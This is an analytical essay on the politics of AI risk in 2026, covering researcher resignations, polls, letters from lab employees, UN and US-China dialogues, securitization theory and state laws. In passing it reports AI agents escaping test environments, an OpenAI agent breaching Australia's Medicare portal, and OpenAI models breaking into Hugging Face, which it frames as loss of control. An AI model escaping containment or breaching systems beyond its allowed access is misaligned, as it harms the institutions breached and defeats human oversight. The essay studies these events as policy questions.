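On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. According to PBS, he wrote that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, publicly agreed with him. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

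Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye" a week later. Coxon's argument was hardly new, but his readers had heard over the summer about models that broke out of their test environments. This fits the idea that a forecast gains force when a real event looks like a preview of it.

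Coxon also fits Beck's picture of the lone insider who makes a hidden danger public. He left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. That answers a common suspicion, described in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that AI companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors and attract favourable regulation. He could not prove that AI will kill anyone, but the public learned that some of the people building it believe it might and are building it anyway. This revelation about the companies is fairly close to what Snowden revealed about the state.

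In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Beck wanted employees to resist while still in their jobs. Someone who leaves can speak more freely but soon has nothing new to reveal. Hubinger stayed and spoke out, which is closer to Beck's idea, though his ability to do so depended on his employer's tolerance rather than on any legal duty.

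Australia had an actual incident in June, when an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September. Information Age reported in November 2026, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

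### Worried people, few marchers

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults two weeks earlier, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That blog says the September warnings raised the numbers, but its earlier figure, 53 per cent in October 2025, comes from a YouGov survey that asked how *likely* AI was to destroy humanity. People can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely, so the difference between the two polls does not measure Coxon's effect.

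YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison over time. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. A shock of the kind Beck described should change people's minds more widely than that.

Extinction is not people's main fear about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

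SmarterArticles argues that all this concern has moved almost nobody to act, and cites a march in London that drew about 300 people. Its organizers called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The march took place on 28 February 2026, so the turnout shows how few people had been moved to protest by three years of earlier warnings. It cannot show how people responded to Coxon, who resigned more than six months later.

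Data centres have provoked a stronger public reaction. The Center for AI Safety reported that Americans held 142 protests against them in 42 states on 18 July 2026. Residents feared higher electricity bills, noise, air pollution and heavy use of water. The protests are roughly what one would expect from the Seismic test, since these harms are close to home. Humans First, the conservative group that coordinated the protests, demanded that "each community must be able to decide". Beck would have recognized neighbours forcing their way into a company's decisions, but these neighbours were defending their own towns, which required no new sense of duty to strangers.

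### Which of these was a shock

None of the episodes of 2026 meets Beck's definition of a shock, which must leave a lasting mark on many people. Coxon's post reached an enormous audience, but a view may last only a few seconds, and the polls measured concern rather than lasting change. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the affair as a "hazard" because no harm had yet occurred. Bengio addressed his appeal to people who were already worried. The Medicare breach was at least an event, and it violated governments' strong expectation that they will hear promptly when someone breaks into their systems. But its effects were minor, and most Australians could not have noticed it when it happened.

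Warnings about AI are most likely to shock AI researchers themselves. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property. Coxon himself gave up his shares. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that people in AI safety are unusual because warnings of mortal danger move them to act. A forecast alone may therefore shock people who know the subject well enough to find it vivid. In Beck's scheme these people are a carrier group, and their fear does not show that they have persuaded anyone else.

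Yet much of the public already expects reform. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In 2025, well before Coxon's post, Trippenbach and colleagues had described public opinion as broadly in favour of strong regulation. If this is the beginning of a normative horizon, it formed without the shock that Beck thought came first. But these answers may mean little, since telling a pollster that one supports regulation requires no sacrifice. And although 91 per cent considered guardrails important, Quinnipiac's question was about what the United States should do, not what Americans owe anyone else.

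## Whether alarm about AI leads to global, national or corporate control

Most Americans tell pollsters they want safety standards for AI companies, but that leaves open who would set them and who could enforce them. Governments could do this together or separately, or the companies could do it themselves. Beck's complaint about organized irresponsibility suggests comparing these outcomes by whether the people exposed to a risk gain a say over those who create it. Beck never applied this test to AI politics, so the answers are inferences from his theory.

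The answer also depends on the kind of measure. Nobody is obliged to meet a demand. A government that backs out of a declaration faces embarrassment, while anyone who breaches a binding rule can be punished.

### A letter from inside the companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 people signed it at first, and 1,224 had signed by the next day, when the blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

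The letter argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would not. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one, with a third party to support it.

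The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But according to a count quoted by thezvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, only 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had signed.

Beck expected carrier groups to name a danger's victims and culprits as well as a remedy. This letter names no victims, and the only culprit it names is competitive pressure. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, accused it of "softpedaling". He noted that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing would close it at once. According to thezvi, the vagueness was deliberate and worth it because people could sign without endorsing any particular account of the danger.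 That is probably true, but a letter written so that colleagues can sign it does little to make outsiders aware that they are the ones at risk.

Some signatories considered the outsiders. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of progress should go through democratic processes, which are impossible unless the public has the necessary information. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and added that "you can even throw in all the other countries" that would follow their lead. Ball's approach leaves most of the people at risk with no say, though it may be good diplomacy.

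A statement launched by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, in 2025 comes closer to Beck's hopes because it makes public consent a condition of going ahead. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported on it. The statement remains a demand, though, and does not explain how to measure buy-in across the world.

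### Seats at the table

Governments have met regularly about AI since November 2023, when the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Companies added voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul meeting in May 2024. The Bletchley meeting had the word "safety" in its title, but the Paris meeting of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi meeting of February 2026 was called the AI Impact Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. None of the four meetings produced a binding rule.

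The United Nations now has two AI bodies, both with limited mandates. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific panel of 40 members from all UN regions and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with all 193 member states invited. The panel has a three-year mandate. The Center on International Cooperation (2026) reports in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The dialogue's new chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Their predecessors recorded that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance.

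The panel shares the alarm. When it released its preliminary report in July, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Tanner and colleagues note that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies in that report because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. In September, however, the panel called for stronger safeguards in its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in. Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal they did not intend, was capable enough to pursue that goal and ran somewhere that let it do so. He said all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", as quoted in Global Issues' *UN panel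 calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, expressed a concern very close to Beck's in remarks published by the United Nations (2026). He warned that governments and ordinary people lose influence over the result if AI keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. Of the existing bodies, the dialogue comes closest to giving people exposed to AI's risks a say, but it has made no decisions that they could influence.

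Many governments also have rather different aims for it than the letter's signatories do. In consultations before Geneva, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with acquiring the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75 per cent and China about 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so a government with hardly any may well regard being left out as the main injustice. That is a norm of global justice, as Beck predicted, but it comes from expecting benefits at least as much as from expecting catastrophe.

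The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, have begun to discuss AI risks directly. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced few major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups it created. On 20 November, after the two presidents had met again in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced their agreement that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work in practice.

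An incident channel between rivals is a fair example of cosmopolitization, because neither government has to care about humanity to want a warning when a model escapes control. But the channel connects only two governments, and the commitments so far are declarations that the leaders who made them could abandon at any time.

### When the nation is the thing to protect

*Securitization* occurs when a speaker with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable and the relevant audience accepts this, making measures acceptable that would normally be unthinkable. The theory comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in what became known as the Copenhagen School. The thing under threat is usually a state. In *macrosecuritization* it is larger than a nation, and in debates about extinction it is humanity as a whole.

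The political scientist Nathan Sears studied ten attempts to get governments to treat something as a threat to humanity, from atomic energy in the 1940s to climate change and AI. He found that the attempts fail when the great powers do not agree that the common danger comes before their other concerns, usually because of a competing story about national survival. After 1945, for example, some scientists and diplomats wanted international control of atomic energy, but the great powers feared losing an arms race more than they feared atomic weapons, so they built the weapons. Mutual restraint is the obvious policy for protecting humanity, but a government focused on protecting its own nation has an obvious reason to try to stay ahead. Sears also counted some full or partial successes, including the ozone layer, nuclear non-proliferation and the ban on biological weapons.

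A critic of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* turned this argument against it. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must win. The critic counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to a race with China and only one unambiguously to the danger from AI itself. The critic's main point does not depend on these crude counts. It is that the essays would help create the dangerous world they describe if leaders came to believe that survival requires supremacy in AI, because those leaders would race even if nobody were close behind and would find it very hard to slow down later.

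One problem with the historical part of the argument is that governments may describe a technology in national terms, and resist international control of it, because it is militarily useful. If so, their language did not cause the resistance, and changing it would not have helped. CFCs were easier to give up than atomic bombs partly because CFCs were no use for winning a war. Even the ban on biological weapons fits this objection, since American leaders had come to doubt the weapons' military value before they agreed to the ban.

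Aschenbrenner's answer was that a comfortable lead gives a country time to make its AI safe. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues more modestly for "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China go on competing but still reduce the risks by being pragmatic and not aiming too high. Bessent's interview after Shenzhen gives this some support. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he presented the military agreement as separate from the competition, but also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Earlier that week his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Global and national ways of talking about AI risk can therefore coexist for a while. Sears's cases suggest that the national one wins when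 they conflict, and keeping humans in charge of major attacks does little to weaken either side's competitive position.

The US government has also used national security powers to hold back AI models, which no summit has done. According to Nolan, the Trump administration's export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks in 2026, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases are evidence that governments can stop a powerful company. But Nolan describes the administration as acting with few rules and little transparency. Neither ordinary Americans nor people elsewhere had a say in these decisions.

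### One word for different things

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, doubt that it would help if governments talked about AI in the same terms. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each jurisdiction they built a network of terms, linking those that tend to occur within 15 words of each other. They then identified which terms had the most links, which were linked to other well-connected terms, and which tended to appear near "safety". They measured the association with "safety" using a score that is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always appear together.

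In the European texts, the term most closely associated with "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38, and in the Chinese texts "stability", at 0.24. The best-connected terms in the European texts concerned procedures such as conformity assessment, while those in the American texts concerned sectors such as education, employment and finance, and those in the Chinese texts concerned generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three are regulating different things under the same name, and that coordination fails more because of this than because of any disagreement about values.

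Their evidence supports a weaker claim. "Health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law, so its high score may be poor evidence of how officials think about AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some difference from English would appear whatever the policies were. Donald Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so part of the American material describes a policy that no longer exists. Still, the summit in Washington gave a small confirmation that shared words can mean little. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Xinhua's report of the same agreement called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

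Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question whether an agreement among governments to protect humanity would turn out as well as Sears hoped. They ask who gets to define "humanity", a word that powerful people have often used while excluding others from it. Treating everyone as a single endangered species also hides that some people produce the danger and others mostly suffer it. They fear that a "global security elite" would act within the existing international hierarchy and pass off its own interests as everyone's. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which in their view leads to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive policing. Emergency powers aimed at risks might have no natural end, because a mere possibility of harm never quite passes the way a threat eventually does.

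This is a serious objection to any plan that treats a worldwide emergency as emancipation. It is a weaker argument against international rules in general, because a treaty can give small countries votes and inspectors. Hobson and Corry do not offer an alternative, but their question about who speaks for humanity is the right one to ask about AI, where employees of AI companies so often take that role.

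### Rules written with the companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are due to hire their auditors before the standards are set.

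Beck's concept of relations of definition, the power to settle what counts as a risk, applies to OpenAI's safety policy. The policy defines a "critical" level of danger at which the company has promised to pause development. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts told Fortune that a model might have crossed that level. When Nolan wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed whether one had. The company had written the definition, held most of the evidence and would decide whether its own promise applied. Outsiders also depend on companies to learn of incidents, as the Australian government found after the Medicare breach. Hugging Face was an exception, since it detected the intrusion itself and told the police days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

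Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would shift some of this power. He wants legislation that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside the companies and lets the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out smaller rivals, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

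Sacks wants less regulation, but people who want more of it make a similar case against the companies. They say talk of doom advertises the product, because only something very powerful could end the world. They also argue that it makes the builders look like the only people qualified to judge the danger, and that it moves attention from harms companies could be sued for today to one that nobody can yet prove. There is plenty of evidence that companies have influence. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives had a working lunch with heads of government. The following month, a UN agency launched a commission that seats heads of state beside executives from firms such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues describe this as part of a broader trend. Agreeing to slow down together would also suit companies already ahead. Geoff Penington, one of the letter's signatories at OpenAI,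 acknowledged that it raises antitrust issues.

But influence does not make the warnings insincere. Bengio does not work for an AI company and has urged safety-minded employees to leave such companies. The Nobel laureates who signed the 2025 statement want superintelligence prohibited, so they are unlikely to be promoting it. Jason Tucker and colleagues objected in Tech Policy Press that the UN panel's report "does not establish its independence". But they would have to show that the companies had shaped its findings, and a panel that tells governments the companies cannot guarantee safety is unlikely to be serving them. The claim about distraction is even weaker, at least for ordinary readers, given the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi.

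Some laws also bind the companies. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), so it would do little to keep smaller companies out of the market. Amodei's plan could still favour incumbents if its tests are expensive and apply to everyone, so the charge of capture depends on details such as cost and exemptions.

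These laws do better on Beck's test than the accord does. Voters can remove the legislators who wrote them, and companies must disclose information they could otherwise keep private. But those voters live in a few American states, while the danger, if real, extends to everyone. The laws also don't let anyone outside a company veto the training of a model.

The legislators seem to know how little they can do. In a letter of September 2026, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws asked the companies to work together, writing that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". Lawmakers were thus asking the companies to restrain themselves, little more than a month after the companies' employees had asked Washington for help because no company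 could restrain itself alone. The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, and Wolfe, in his statement on signing the July letter, noted that many experts think AI could begin rapidly improving itself within two years.
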